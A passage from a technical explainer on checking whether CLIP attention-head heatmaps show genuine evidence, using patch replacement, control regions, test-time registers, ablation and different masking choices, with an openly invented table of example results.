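4. Repeat both replacements with the high-norm tokens moved into an added token, using test-time registers.

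The scale of the final normalisation depends on the whole image, so a replacement could change every head's score just by changing that scale. All the calculations should therefore use the original image's mean and spread.

With an original score of 0.12, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Case | Score after replacing marked patches | Score after replacing other patches | Likely meaning |
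|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.11 | The evidence depends on pixels in the marked region |
| B | 0.11 | 0.04 | The marked tokens hold evidence from the other region |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | The evidence comes from both regions, or any replacement disturbs the head |
| D | 0.11 | 0.11 | The evidence comes from somewhere else, or either region alone is enough |

Only case A supports the usual reading of the heatmap. The copying example in the previous section would produce case B, where the heatmap highlights the grass but the evidence comes from the dog. Replacing a third region that shows neither the dog nor anything related to it would help to explain case C. If this also lowers the score to 0.05, the head is probably reacting to the damage itself. For case D, one could replace both regions at once.

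One can also ask how a replacement changed the score. If α′ and s′ are the values after it, then

$$H-H'=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(s_i-s'_i)+\sum_i(\alpha_i-\alpha'_i)\,s'_i$$

The first sum is the change due to the tokens' contents, and the second is the change due to the head's attention weights. If nearly all of the drop comes from the second sum, the pixels helped determine where the head attended but were not the main source of the information it read.

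The repeat with an added token matters because high-norm tokens can move when the image changes. They tend to appear on patches that resemble their neighbours, and a plain grey mask creates such patches. High-norm tokens might therefore move to the masked area and change the head's score for a reason unrelated to dogs.

If case A appears both with and without the added token, high-norm tokens are unlikely to be the explanation. If case C turns into case A when the token is added, high-norm tokens probably caused the drop after the second replacement. If the bright spot moves to the added token before any pixels are replaced, the head would have been reading mainly from high-norm tokens, and its content would have no reliable position in the image.

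Any of these conclusions requires testing many images. It would also be useful to paste a dog into pictures without one. If the head's score for "dog" rises and its bright spot moves with the pasted dog, the region's pixels are sufficient as well as necessary to drive the head.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the first half of such a test on a convolutional aircraft classifier. Blurring the regions where selected features were active lowered the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions. Suppressing the features had a much smaller effect and never changed the prediction. The pixels in a region can therefore affect a model's output even if the feature that marks them has little effect on it.

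Ablation is also needed to test whether a head matters to the output, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes it as stronger evidence than correlation. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off the 144 heads of a base-size CLIP one at a time, and removing a single harmful head raised average recall in a retrieval test by up to 1.2 per cent. A map for such a head could pass every step above even though the head makes CLIP worse. Measuring the size of a head's contribution can't replace ablation, because the rest of the network can respond when the head is removed, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also notes for language models.

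### Are masked images a fair test?

CLIP's training images rarely contain grey rectangles, so a head's score might fall because the masked image is unusual, even if the hidden pixels provided none of the evidence for that score.

*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) provides some evidence on how much the unfamiliarity of masked images matters. It compared ordinary CLIP with a version trained on partly masked images. When more than 20 per cent of the image was hidden, the second model was more accurate, but only by about 0.7 per cent. A third model, also trained to reconstruct images, was over six times as accurate as CLIP when more than 80 per cent was hidden. Unfamiliarity thus seems to be a small problem for moderate masks, such as hiding 20 of 196 patches, and possibly a large one for heavy masks, although the third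 model's other training may explain part of its advantage. These figures are for whole-image accuracy, however, and a single head could be more sensitive.

Replacing an equal area elsewhere removes only part of the problem. Both images then contain the same kind of mask, but a grey square over a cloudy sky changes very little, while the same square over a dog's face adds sharp edges and removes a lot of detail. The control region should therefore have about as much contrast and detail as the marked one, and ideally overlap another object.

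The choice of replacement matters too. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) replaces image tokens at the input with their average over many images, which removes the content but keeps typical values. In CLIP, one could do the same before adding the position embeddings. An average of many patches is unlike any real patch, so a piece of another photograph may be better. It looks natural apart from its borders, but it adds new content. For example, replacing the dog's face with a patch of cat might lower the score for "dog" by adding evidence against that label.

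Each replacement has a different flaw. If the head's score falls by similar amounts when the region is blurred, averaged or replaced with several unrelated natural patches, and changes little when the control region is altered in the same ways, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the fall. If the score falls only with grey squares, the head is probably reacting to the squares themselves.
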